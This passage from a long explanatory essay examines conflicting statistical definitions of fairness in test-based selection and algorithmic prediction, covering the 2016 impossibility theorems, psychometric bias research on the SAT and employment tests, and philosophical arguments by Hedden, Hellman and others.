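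For independence and separation, we can use selection rates. A group's selection rate combines the selected shares of those who would succeed and those who would fail, weighted by how many there are of each. If both shares are the same in the two groups, then

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (selected share of those who would succeed − selected share of those who would fail)

In the example with 72 places, the gap is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2), or 0.08, which matches the difference between the selection rates of 40% and 32%. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the college selects people who would fail at the same rate as people who would succeed.

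Some of the older work dropped out. Correlations have almost disappeared as a way of defining fairness, although Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that they are much easier to estimate than full independence. They also suit graded outcomes, whereas in both 2016 theorems people fall into two classes. Thorndike's concern with a group's share of the places has no equivalent in the three main headings. Fixed places became less central, but the results in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) also cover a court that must detain a fixed share of defendants.

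### How severe is the conflict if small gaps are acceptable?

A college might accept two rates that differ by a few percentage points. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, but its guarantee is loose. Suppose two groups have base rates of 0.3 and 0.5. If the conditions may be off by 5% in relative terms, these base rates count as approximately equal, so the theorem doesn't limit how inaccurate the score can be. If the conditions may be off by only 1%, those who would succeed must have an average score of at least about 0.9.

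The equation behind the exact theorem is more informative. Let D be the difference between the average scores of people who would succeed and people who would fail, which is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. If the score is calibrated, the groups' gaps in these two averages must themselves have a weighted average of

gap in base rates × (1 − D)

With the same base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 under the normal model, a test with a correlation of 0.5 gives a D of only 0.16 in the higher group, so the groups' average scores must differ by about 17 points out of a possible 20. Reducing the difference to 5 points would require a D of 0.75, and therefore a correlation of about 0.96, which is far higher than any admissions test achieves.

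A weaker test instead reduces the conflict between equal error rates and equal selection rates. When error rates are equal, the gap in selection rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by how well the decisions separate applicants who would succeed from those who would not, so it shrinks as the test gets worse. How much a college has to give up therefore depends on which two conditions it wants, as well as on the base rates.

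Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, are much more optimistic. They derive a formula for the share of possible combinations of error rates that are acceptable at a given tolerance. With base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and a tolerance of 5 points, it gives 75%. But the formula covers false positives, false negatives and overall accuracy, which can all be equal across groups with different base rates. For example, if both error rates are 20% in each group, accuracy is 80% in each.

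They then replace accuracy with PPV, which restores the conflict, and use a computer to count the arithmetically possible combinations of rates. Across all the base rates they tried, the count rises from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they find many solutions when the base rates differ by less than 20 points.

A test may be unable to produce a combination that is arithmetically possible. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.5 in both groups, the base rates are 0.3 and 0.5, and the college sets one cutoff per group. Under the normal model, the college can keep all three gaps within 5 points only by selecting at most about 4% of the higher-rate group and less than 1% of the lower. It then selects about 7% of those who would succeed in the higher-rate group and 2% in the lower. That gap is within 5 points, but an applicant who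 would succeed is more than three times as likely to get in if they belong to the higher-rate group.

Bell and colleagues also ran an experiment on five real datasets, including Ukrainian school examinations and American census data. They fixed the number of people to select, as the testers had, and searched for a set of that size that approximately equalized both error rates and PPV. They repeated this for 32 combinations of an outcome and a grouping such as sex or race, and found at least one size that worked for all but 3. One exception was the Ukrainian examination in German, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. For long travel times in New York, the base rates of racial groups ranged from 49% to 69%, but they found suitable sets for selecting anywhere from 5% to 55% of people.

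However, the search used the actual outcomes, so it shows only that a suitable set of people exists. Picking those people from what a college knows when they apply is much harder, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a model is still an open problem. Their result shows that a difference in base rates doesn't always rule out approximate agreement, but it doesn't show that an ordinary predictor can achieve it.

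Matsui Smola and Smola tested decisions based on actual predictions, using COMPAS and two sets of income data. They measured how well a rule distinguished the two outcome classes by subtracting its false positive rate from its true positive rate. In all 30 combinations of dataset and random split, they could equalize both error rates between the groups without reducing this difference for the group that was harder to predict. Only the decisions about the group that was easier to predict became less accurate than they could have been. The college in the earlier example faced the same choice when it considered deciding some of the higher group's applications by lottery.

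They also prove that no finite list of such criteria can guarantee that two groups' data are the same, even if the groups have equal base rates, because another criterion could always reveal a difference. In practice the remaining difference can be too small to measure, as it was on COMPAS after they had satisfied the two most informative criteria.

Researchers cannot escape the conflict by resampling data until the base rates match, because this changes the base rates in the dataset but not among the actual applicants. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a warning from Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data in this way. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but an absolute disparity of about 10% remained when they used data from audit studies.

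Base rates can change if people respond to the selection rule, for example by investing more in the skills it rewards. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* proves that a designer who accounts for these responses can achieve both equal error rates and equal PPVs, even when the groups face different costs and the information available about them differs. The 2016 theorems still hold for any fixed population, but here the rule helps determine the population's base rates.

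## Would a better test or a better measure of success remove the conflict?

Most of the conflicts described so far depend on imperfect prediction. Better tests would help, because most of the rules agree when prediction is perfect, but in practice the rules converge slowly as tests improve.

Groups A and B from the earlier example have average grades half an SD apart, so 50% of group A and 31% of group B would succeed. The college selects half of group A and uses one of three rules to set group B's cutoff. The table shows the share of group B that the college selects under each rule, assuming the test predicts equally well in both groups.

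| Correlation between test and grades | Regression | Thorndike | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 31% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 31% | 43% |
| 0.66 | 22% | 31% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 29% | 31% | 36% |
| 1.0 | 31% | 31% | 31% |

Real tests belong in the upper rows. A 2018 presentation for the personnel assessment association IPAC lists published correlations of 0.51 and 0.66 between cognitive ability and job performance, and 0.59 between the SAT and first-year grades. These figures are adjusted. Researchers usually raise the observed correlation because they have outcomes only for people who were selected and because supervisors rate inconsistently. The raw correlations can be much lower. *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2010) cites US Employment Service data in which a test correlated only 0.15 with supervisors' ratings of White workers.

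Researchers dispute the adjustments. Richardson and Norgate (2015), in *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, question the usual figure of about 0.5. A 2022 reanalysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues challenged the belief that cognitive ability is the best predictor of job performance and found that structured interviews may be better, according to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?* from SIOP, the professional society for work psychologists. A reply, *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, cites American military data in which tests correlated 0.44 to 0.55 with hands-on tests of job performance. But even at 0.66, the highest of these figures, Cole's rule selects nearly twice as many members of group B as the regression rule does.

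Making the test more accurate would raise its correlation with later success only slightly. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. If a test with a reliability of 0.90 correlates 0.50 with grades, removing all the chance variation would raise the correlation only to 0.50 ÷ √0.90, or 0.53. The correlation would still fall short of 1 for other reasons, such as illness, money trouble and bad teaching after the test. Inconsistent outcome measures lower the correlation more, since supervisors' ratings may have a reliability of only about 0.52, but the adjusted correlations usually allow for that already.

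### Equal measurement with unequal errors

Perhaps a test doesn't have to predict perfectly, as long as it measures ability in the same way in every group. Psychometricians call this measurement invariance. For every level of ability,

P(score | ability, group A) = P(score | ability, group B)

Cleary compared the later outcomes of people with equal scores, whereas this condition compares the scores of people with equal ability. It doesn't use grades or ratings, so a biased outcome measure can't distort it. Borsboom and colleagues prefer it to Cleary's as a definition of an unbiased test, partly because hers requires someone to choose an outcome and a time to measure it.

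If a test meets this condition, a single cutoff gives equally able applicants the same chance of selection. The groups' error rates can still differ, although several people Borsboom and colleagues consulted thought they would be equal. In the earlier example, a test that treated equally able people identically wrongly rejected 13% of the able applicants in one group and 5% in the other, because more of the first group were close to the threshold.

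Borsboom and colleagues call this a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that is absent from every subgroup appears when the subgroups are combined. They compare it to two departments hiring from 50 women and 50 men. The police hire 80% of their applicants and the fire department hires 30%, regardless of sex. If 40 women and 10 men apply to the police and the rest apply to the fire department, 35 women and 20 men get jobs. Levels of ability correspond to the departments. The groups are treated alike at each level, but they are spread differently across the levels.

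To see how large the error gaps could be, they simulated two groups of equal size whose average abilities were one SD apart. The college wants the ablest 5% or 25% of all applicants but has only their test scores. The gap in able applicants' chances of selection was consistently between 5 and 10 points, and the gap in the share of selected applicants who were able reached as much as 20 points with less reliable tests. These figures, worked out from their setup, are for a college that admits 25%:

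| Test reliability | Able applicants selected, higher group | Able applicants selected, lower group | Selected applicants who are able, higher group | Selected applicants who are able, lower group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 78% | 71% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 84% | 91% | 81% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even with an excellent reliability of 0.95, the gaps are still 6 and 10 points. The SAT's reliability in the general population is usually above 0.80 and often above 0.90, but Borsboom and colleagues point out that it will be lower among applicants to a single college, because they tend to have similar abilities. For example, if the variance in true ability among those applicants is half that of the general population, a reliability of 0.90 falls to 0.82.

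One proposed remedy, the "dog bone method," gives extra questions to anyone who scores near the cutoff, where most mistakes happen. It is named for the shape of a plot of scores against ability, which would be pinched in the middle. This would reduce the gaps without treating the groups differently, and would cost less than lengthening the test for everyone. But it can't do much about able students who later fail for other reasons, because it corrects mistakes about applicants' ability at the time of the test.

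### Equal measurement or equal prediction

Measurement invariance also conflicts with Cleary's definition. The psychometrician Roger Millsap proved in 1997 that when a single ability underlies the scores and groups differ in it, a test generally can't both measure that ability the same way in each group and have one prediction line for all of them.

The reason is that a test score is partly luck. A person with a high score probably had some good luck, so the best estimate of their ability is somewhat closer to their group's average. If ability and luck are normally distributed and ability varies equally in both groups, then

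estimated ability = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group's average ability

Suppose the groups' average abilities are 50 and 40 on the test's scale, and the reliability within each group is 0.8. If an applicant from each group scores 45, their estimated abilities are 46 for the applicant from the higher group and 44 for the other. If each point of ability adds 0.03 to a student's expected grade in both groups, their expected grades differ by 0.06. A common prediction line therefore overpredicts the lower group's grades, even though the test measures both groups in the same way.

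A test maker could bring the two lines together by making the test unfair in the other sense. In this example, the test would have to score members of the lower group 2.5 points below equally able members of the higher group. An applicant from the lower group who scores 45 would then have an estimated ability of 46, the same as the applicant from the higher group. Borsboom and colleagues note that adding questions biased against the lower-scoring group could achieve this.

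So a test can pass Cleary's check because it is biased. Wicherts and Millsap (2009) make this point in *The absence of underprediction does not imply the absence of measurement bias*. An employer who only wants accurate forecasts may still prefer equal prediction lines, but cannot cite them as evidence that the test measures everyone equally well.

Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, checked both properties on the same data, which researchers rarely do. They used SAT scores, high school grades and first-year college grades from 176 colleges. They rejected measurement invariance for the SAT mathematics test in 74.5% of the entering classes where they compared Black and white students. On average, Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower on this test than white students with the same estimated ability. They did not find the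 same problem in the SAT writing test.

This is serious evidence against the mathematics test, but it isn't conclusive. Nobody observes ability directly, so the method estimates it from what the SAT tests and high school grades have in common. It also assumes that at least one of these measures works the same way in both groups. If that measure favors one group, the estimate for the mathematics test will be wrong.

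### When the outcome is biased

Grades and supervisors' ratings are also measurements, often made by people with prejudices. Every definition in the dispute except fixed quotas and equal selection rates takes these measurements as given.

In the earlier example, group B averaged 40 on the test and group A averaged 50, but both groups earned average grades of 2.5, so the test was unfair to group B by Cleary's definition. If instructors mark group B down by an average of 0.25, its recorded average falls to 2.25 and one line fits both groups, so the bias in the grades hides the bias in the test. If they mark group B down by 0.40 instead, the line overpredicts group B's recorded grades by 0.15, and the college may conclude that the test favors group B.

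The other definitions don't detect biased grading either. With a markdown of 0.25, only 31% of group B appear able to succeed, although 50% deserve to, so Thorndike's rule gives the group fewer places. Cole's rule protects only the students whose biased grades would reach the pass mark. Lenient marking would cause the opposite error, making group B's base rate look too high.

A better measure of success could therefore change what each definition requires. It could remove the conflict if the groups would actually succeed equally often and the test predicted equally well for both. In the example, correcting the markdown makes the base rates equal, and all the definitions then give group B a lower cutoff. If the corrected base rates still differ, the definitions still lead to different rules.

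Colleges and employers can look for bias by using a measure of success that depends less on personal judgment, such as anonymously marked exams or hands-on tests of the job. A hands-on test may not measure whether someone is reliable or works well with others, though, and a written exam may share the admission test's flaws. The American military data are useful because they don't depend on supervisors' opinions, but a strong correlation with a hands-on test doesn't show that either test is equally accurate for every group.

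### Why do common lines overpredict minority grades?

Temp's 1971 study of 13 integrated colleges illustrates the usual finding. At many of the colleges, a single equation did not accurately predict first-year grades for both Black and white students. When Temp predicted Black students' grades with an equation suited to white students, Black students as a group did about as well as predicted, or worse. He found that no single conclusion applied to every college, and advised admissions officers to study their own students.

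Much larger studies have found the same pattern. Mattern and Patterson's *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions* (2013) used College Board data on more than 475,000 students who entered college between 2006 and 2008, and found that common lines consistently overpredicted Black students' grades. This result is compatible with several explanations, although people often cite it as evidence that tests are not biased against minorities, or even favor them.

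One is the unreliability of test scores. As in the example of the two applicants who scored 45, a common line will overpredict the lower group's grades even if the test measures everyone equally. The size of the effect, in SDs of the outcome, is

(correlation between ability and outcome) × (1 − reliability) × (gap in average ability, in SDs)

With a correlation of 0.5 and a one-SD gap in ability, overprediction is 0.05 SDs if the reliability is 0.9 and 0.10 SDs if it is 0.8. In the 2019 study, nearly a quarter of the statistically significant differences in the height of the groups' lines lost significance after Culpepper and colleagues allowed for measurement error. Some may have done so only because the corrected estimates were less precise. More than three quarters remained significant, so unreliable scores probably don't fully explain the differences.

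Another is that the prediction omits something that affects grades. Aguinis and Culpepper (2023) mention academic advising, the difficulty of courses and whether a student is the first in the family to attend college, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*. Suppose money trouble lowers a student's grades by 0.3 points, and affects 40% of one group but only 10% of the other. Among students with equal scores, the first group's grades would then average 0.09 points lower, even with a perfect test. Including money trouble in the formula would make the predictions more accurate but would also count against poorer applicants. A college might do better to offer them more financial aid.

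Biased grading is a third possibility, and a comparison of prediction lines can't distinguish it from the other two. The conclusion also depends on whether we compare students with equal grades or equal test scores. In the original example, where one line fits groups A and B, students with a grade of 2.5 have an average test score of 50 in group A and 42.5 in group B. Someone who compares students with equal grades would conclude the test is biased against group B, while Cleary, who compares students with equal test scores, would find it unbiased. Borsboom and colleagues warn that the usual overprediction results could reverse in this way.

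### The challenge to the statistical evidence

By 2010 most work psychologists agreed that employment tests were equally predictive for different groups, and that where the groups' regression lines differed, the tests overpredicted minority performance. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce challenged both conclusions. They simulated nearly 16 billion samples, using more than three million combinations of sample size, reliability and other conditions, and argued that the standard method of detecting test bias was biased.

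Their first objection was that most studies were too small to detect whether an extra test point predicts a larger improvement for one group than for another (a difference in slopes). In one review of validation studies published between 1983 and 1994, the median sample was 113 people. By their calculation, even a study with 17,020 White and 1,212 African American workers had only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference between correlations of 0.15 and 0.10. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 90,000 White and 32,000 African American workers, and much more consistent ratings.

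Failing to find different slopes is therefore weak evidence that the slopes are equal. They may still be equal, and Aguinis and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know. In a second comparison from the same study, the chance of detecting a difference was only 5%, but the correlations were 0.15 and 0.14, a difference few employers would care about.

Their second objection was that the method finds overprediction too often. They assumed a test reliability of 0.80, a one-SD gap in scores, and no difference between the groups' lines once measurement error is removed. The usual significance test should then find a difference in the lines' height 5% of the time. It finds one 11.7% of the time with 250 people and about 46% of the time with 1,500. Larger samples make the problem worse because the significance test becomes better at detecting the effect of unreliable scores.

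These findings are false if they are taken to show that ability relates to performance differently in the two groups, so Aguinis and colleagues' objection undermines the claim that overprediction shows a test favors minorities. But an employer has only the actual scores, with all their errors, and predictions from those scores will still be slightly too high for the lower-scoring group.

Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, replied with a method that avoids the disputed significance test. They calculated the difference between the groups' regression lines from combined estimates of average scores, average performance and correlations for the groups, after correcting for statistical distortions. Cognitive tests still generally overpredicted African Americans' job performance, whether or not the slopes differed. The finding therefore does not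 depend on the disputed test, but it does not establish that the performance measures were fair.

Aguinis and Culpepper reanalyzed Mattern and Patterson's data in 2023. They compared three models: one with a single line for everyone, one with lines of different heights for each group, and one with lines that also differed in slope. The third model fit best in all 247 comparisons of Black and white students and all 264 comparisons of Latino and white students, even though the measure of fit penalized more complicated models.

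This is strong evidence against assuming one line for everyone, but such a uniform result is surprising. Each comparison included only about 120 Black students on average. In Aguinis and Culpepper's simulations with samples of 1,000, the measure often failed to favor the third model when the slopes differed only slightly. Either the slopes differ substantially at nearly every college, or something about the data or method favors the third model. The result also doesn't show how large the differences are. According to Aguinis and Culpepper, Dahlke and Sackett measured the size of the errors in 2022 and concluded that they were small and mostly overpredictions.

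Researchers disagree even about whether tests underpredict or overpredict Hispanic workers' job performance. In 2020 Christopher Berry and colleagues estimated that tests underpredicted it by 0.21 SDs on average. Sackett, Zhang and Berry (2023), in *Challenging conclusions about predictive bias*, instead used 119 studies that each reported all the necessary figures, and estimated that tests overpredicted it by 0.04 to 0.20 SDs. Part of the disagreement is about how to adjust for employers having already selected the workers in these studies. A firm can follow Temp's advice and study its own staff to check whether its test underpredicts Hispanic workers' performance, but few firms have enough staff to detect an error of this size.

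## Can moral argument single out one definition?

Better tests and better measures of success would reduce the disagreement but not end it, so a college still has to choose a definition. In 1976 the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt argued that this choice depends on ethics. They described three ethical positions on selection that someone might hold before seeing any data, and asked how the statistical definitions related to each.

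### Three positions on what applicants are owed

An *unqualified individualist* thinks the college should admit the applicants it predicts will perform best, using whatever information improves the prediction, including race or sex. A *qualified individualist* agrees, but thinks the college must never use group membership as a predictor, however informative it is. Someone who favors *quotas* thinks each group is entitled to a share of the places, such as one equal to its share of the local population.

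The regression definition is an individualist one. If one regression line fits every group, knowing a person's group doesn't improve the prediction of their grade, so both kinds of individualist want the same cutoff for everyone. When the groups have different lines, the two kinds disagree about the cutoff.

Cole's Case A shows how much can depend on whether a college may consider group membership. The minority averages 40 on the test and the majority 50, but both groups earn the same grades. An unqualified individualist uses a separate prediction line for each group and admits 20 of the 100 minority applicants. A qualified individualist can't consider group membership, so everyone faces a cutoff of 57.1, and only four or five minority applicants get in. Under that cutoff, the college rejects a minority applicant who scored 50 and has a 72% chance of success but admits a majority applicant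 who scored 58 and has a 68% chance.

Ignoring group membership hurts the minority in Case A but helps it in the more common pattern, where a single line overpredicts minority grades. In the earlier example of two applicants who both scored 45, the one from the lower-scoring group had an expected grade 0.06 points lower, purely because of the group's average. An unqualified individualist would rank that applicant second, and a qualified individualist would call it a tie. So anyone who supports qualified individualism to protect minorities needs to check first which pattern the data fit. That check isn't needed if their reason is that group membership is an improper basis for a decision.

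Ignoring group membership completely is also hard. If a college drops race from its formula but keeps the applicant's neighborhood, the weight on neighborhood will absorb some of the difference between the groups. A qualified individualist then has to decide whether neighborhood is a legitimate predictor or a proxy for race.

Hunter and Schmidt regarded Thorndike's rule as closer to a quota, because it sets each group's number of places by formula and fills them with the group's highest scorers. One could describe Cole's rule the same way, but in the reversed Case C it gave the minority only 14 of the 100 places, which no supporter of quotas would have wanted. Cole's claim on behalf of able applicants doesn't fit any of the three positions.

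Hunter and Schmidt also found technical faults in the definitions, such as Darlington's use of grades as a stand-in for ability, and concluded that nobody can define fair test use by statistics alone. One also needs to know what the test and the outcome measure, and why the groups differ.

Money trouble, biased grading and an unreliable test can each make a common regression line overpredict a group's grades. An unqualified individualist, who cares only about accurate forecasts, would lower the group's predictions whatever the cause. But if instructors are prejudiced, lowering the predictions turns applicants away because of unfair treatment they haven't yet received.

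Separating the ethical positions clarifies the disagreement but doesn't give anyone a reason to change position. Hunter and Schmidt conceded that they themselves couldn't agree on a definition.

### Values in the formulas

Cole had already written that each definition of bias rests on different values. In the 1976 debate over Petersen and Novick's objections, Linn argued that people had to deal with these values explicitly, and the psychologist Lee Cronbach described fair selection as a problem for political philosophy as well as psychometrics.

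In Case B, for example, Cole's rule gives some places to minority applicants who are less likely to succeed than the majority applicants they displace. There may be good reasons for this exchange, but they aren't in the formula, which only requires two rates to match.

The regression rule also depends on values, though they are easier to miss. A college that follows it admits no minority applicants in Case D. That college has decided that its expected results matter more than the chances of able applicants whose performance the test predicts poorly.

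If the definitions express different values, one response is to state the values and calculate from them, as researchers tried to do with the utility models of the 1970s. After 2016, some philosophers instead asked whether most of the conflicting conditions were requirements of fairness at all. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, pointed out that people who speak of a "fairness tradeoff" assume that both sides capture something important. If equal false positive rates don't, a college loses nothing morally by giving them up.

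### People, coins and rooms

Hedden gave the best-known argument of this kind in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). It concerns whether a prediction is unfair to individuals because of the group they belong to. Hedden listed eleven statistical conditions that might be necessary for fairness, then described a prediction that seems perfectly fair but violates ten of them.

Everyone in a population is randomly given a coin and randomly sent to room A or room B. Each coin is biased and labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Someone has to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to use the number on the label as the person's score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. No other method can be expected to do as well, and this one doesn't depend on which room a person is in.

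Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, Hedden assumes the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. In room A, 9 of the 12 coins labeled 0.75 and 1 of the 8 labeled 0.125 land heads. In room B, 6 of the 10 coins labeled 0.6 and 4 of the 10 labeled 0.4 land heads. The base rate is therefore 50% in both rooms.

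If we treat a prediction of heads as selection and heads as success, we can compare the rooms by the older definitions too:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| Selection rate ÷ base rate (Thorndike) | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Selected share of those who succeed (Cole) | 90% | 60% |
| Rejected share of those who fail (converse of Cole) | 70% | 60% |
| Successful share of those selected (Linn) | 75% | 60% |
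| Failing share of those rejected (converse of Linn) | 87.5% | 60% |
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Average score of those who succeed | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of those who fail | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Every row differs between the rooms. Of the eleven conditions, only calibration within groups holds, because a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of heads in either room. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for a fair prediction. The rooms have equal base rates, so the violations can't be due to unequal base rates, which is how readers of the 2016 theorems usually explain them.

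The figures differ because room A's coins are mostly easy to call and room B's are close to even, so the same method makes twice as many mistakes in room B. The method treats borderline cases the same way in both rooms, as the equal risk definition requires.

Forcing the error rates to match would make the predictions for room A worse without helping anyone in room B. Nobody can predict room B's coins any better, so the predictor would have to make more mistakes in room A. To match room B, it would correctly identify 6 of room A's 10 heads people instead of 9, and wrongly predict heads for 4 people instead of 3. If room A were the disadvantaged group, a rule meant to protect it would harm it. In *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel gave a similar warning about requiring equal error rates.

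Hedden replies to the objection that guessing about coins can't be unfair to anyone because nothing depends on the guesses. People who raise this objection, Hedden says, already concede that the predictions are fair. If the trouble begins when someone acts on the predictions, it is more natural to call the action unfair. A belief can also wrong someone without any action, as when a person discounts a witness's testimony because of the witness's race. And Hedden thinks that adding prizes for some predictions would not make the method unfair to the people in either room.

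### Would Cole have accepted the coin argument?

Cole's Case C is very similar, with equal base rates and a test that predicts well for the majority but poorly for the minority. Yet Cole thought the minority had a complaint, and her rule gave it far more places than the equal risk rule did.

The two cases differ in why prediction is poor. A coin's label gives all the information available before the toss, so a person in room B whose coin lands heads can't complain that the predictor should have predicted it. But a college could look for a better test, read an applicant's work or hold an interview, which is why Cole held the institution responsible for a weak test.

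So the coin argument is strongest when the college has already learned what it reasonably can. If the college relies on a test that it knows works badly for one group, and has not looked for another test, treating equal scores equally is a weak defense. But that doesn't automatically justify Cole's remedy of lowering the minority's cutoff. The college could instead improve its information about the minority, and would then avoid admitting more people who fail.

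### Are people like coins?

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) raises a different objection. One can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but a court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so it has to predict from what happened to other, similar people. Viganò and colleagues argue that this difference matters morally.

Viganò and colleagues compare two ways for a car insurer to set a customer's premium. The insurer could use only the customer's own driving record, or it could also use the accidents of other people of the same age and sex. In the second case, the customer may pay more because of what strangers did. They think this conflicts with a right to be treated as an individual, though other considerations can outweigh that right. They cite interviews in which some people accepted predictions based on a person's own past but objected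 to predictions based on other people's.

The philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that the contrast is unclear because individual evidence also relies on generalizations. Viganò and colleagues reply that generalizing from one person's history still differs from generalizing from a crowd, just as tossing one coin a thousand times differs from tossing a thousand coins once each.

Even if the objection is right, it applies to nearly all admissions testing. A test score is a fact about the applicant, but its meaning comes from a regression line fitted to earlier students. The objection therefore applies to Cleary's, Thorndike's and Cole's rules alike, and can't by itself justify choosing one over the others.

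Viganò and colleagues need a further step to bring the statistical conditions back. If predicting from other people's data is wrong unless something justifies it, the justification may have conditions. Suppose such a prediction raises the chance of preventing a serious wrong from 60% to 80%. They suggest that this gain might make the prediction fair only if the harm from mistakes is also proportionate across groups, and that equal error rates might be what makes it proportionate. They don't claim to know which condition is right, only that a counterexample about coins can't exclude any of them for predictions about people.

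That is logically correct, but Hedden also gives a version without coins. In it, any calibrated method predicts whether real people will repay a loan, and those people are assigned at random to two rooms. The error rates may differ between the rooms, yet nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room. The method could be fitted to other people's records, so this version seems to meet the objection. Viganò and colleagues would have to say that equal error rates are necessary only between groups such as races and sexes, and then explain why. History and current discrimination could be a reason, but that reason would no longer depend on the difference between people and coins.

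### Comparing errors as a warning sign

Deborah Hellman, a law professor, defended comparisons of error rates in 2020. She argued that calibration concerns what we should believe about people, while fairness concerns how we treat them. She was especially interested in the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, because it may reveal how a decision maker weighs the two kinds of mistake. By ProPublica's count, COMPAS had a false positive rate of 45% and a false negative rate of 28% for Black defendants, compared with 23% and 48% for white defendants. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.5, so the mistakes tended to be too harsh for Black defendants and too lenient for white defendants. This could mean that somebody cared less about wrongly detaining Black people.

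The ratios can also differ when mistakes carry the same weight in both groups, as in Hedden's rooms, where they are 3 and 1. The gap is proportionally larger in the college example. The college uses one prediction line and one cutoff of 50, and has not decided to be stricter with group B. The ratio is still 1 in group A and about 0.13 in group B, because most of the mistakes about group B are rejections of people who would have succeeded.

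These examples don't refute Hellman's position, because she treats unequal ratios as a possible sign of unfairness, not as unfairness itself. Hedden accepts that violations of any of the ten rejected conditions may also be evidence of unfairness. Hellman and Hedden may still disagree about how strong that evidence is. Hedden says its strength depends on the base rates and on how many clear and unclear cases each group contains, which we can't learn from an error rate alone.

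The coin case suggests that such evidence can be strong. If the 40 people were assigned to the two rooms at random, 20 to each, the chance of getting exactly Hedden's arrangement would be about 1 in 138 billion. This doesn't affect his argument, which needs only a possible case. But someone who found a gap like this between two real groups would be right to look for a cause, because luck would be a very poor explanation.

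Hellman also argued that using group membership can sometimes make an algorithm fairer. Case A is a good example.

### Is calibration necessary?

Hedden's example rules out every condition except calibration, but one example doesn't prove that calibration is necessary. Hedden also argues for calibration directly, on the grounds that a score should be equally good evidence about everyone who gets it. If a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance for one group and a 50% chance for another, anyone who takes it at face value will misjudge at least one group.

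This runs into the disagreement between the two kinds of individualist. Hedden considers a variation in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. The only calibrated scores are then 0.1 for people in room A and 0.3 for people in room B, so using them means judging everyone entirely by their room. Hedden would rather give up the ban on using group membership than calibration, but doesn't claim to have shown that this is right. A qualified individualist would keep the ban and give up calibration.

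Other philosophers doubt that calibration is always required. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration implies unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. For example, employers rarely check whether an enthusiastic reference predicts equally good work from men and women, and few people call them biased for that reason alone. But this may only show that people haven't thought about it. If an employer learned that women did better work than men with equally enthusiastic references, and ignored this, the women it rejected would have a reasonable complaint.

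Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that violating calibration is unfair in some cases but not in others. Their view fits the example in which a common regression line overpredicts a group's grades because prejudiced instructors mark the group down. Calibrating the scores to those grades would lower the group's scores to reflect that prejudice, so leaving them uncalibrated seems fairer.

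### Can weaker conditions avoid the conflict?

Some philosophers have tried to keep part of what the conflicting conditions were meant to protect. In 2022, Benjamin Eva proposed "base rate tracking", which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Every calibrated score meets this condition, including the scores in Hedden's rooms, where both averages are 0.5. But a very bad score can meet it too. If the predictor swapped room B's scores, giving 0.4 to people with 0.6 coins and 0.6 to people with 0.4 coins, the room's average would still be 0.5. The condition can protect a group from scores that are too low overall, but it can't protect individual members from scores that are too low.

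When applied to decisions instead of scores, Eva's condition requires the gap in selection rates to equal the gap in base rates, which is the same as Cahan and Gamliel's constant difference rule. Eva, a philosopher, was trying to say what a fair score requires, and arrived close to a rule that testers had developed for dividing places between groups.

Fabian Beigang proposed comparing error rates and success rates only after matching the groups on the characteristics that legitimately affect the prediction. A difference that remains after matching is harder to explain by the makeup of the groups. In the example with groups A and B, we would compare applicants with the same test scores. Since equal scores mean equal chances of success, the groups' rates no longer differ, and the single cutoff satisfies every matched condition.

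This removes the conflict, but it also leaves out Cole's complaint. She cared about the actual applicants who would succeed, and those in group B still have only about half the chance of selection that those in group A have. A matched comparison can show that the college treats people with the same scores alike, but someone who accepts Cole's view would reply that nobody disputed this. Matching also requires some overlap between the groups, so it can't be used on Hedden's two rooms, which have no labels in common.

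Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, complain that the "genre of much work on algorithmic fairness is tragedy". They introduce a condition called Spanning, which every calibrated score meets but which, unlike calibration, can be met alongside equal error rates outside trivial cases. This weaker condition resolves the moral conflict only if it still protects what people wanted from calibration. If they wanted a score of 0.6 to mean the same thing for everyone, a condition that permits it to mean different things won't satisfy them.

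### The same figures with and without unfairness

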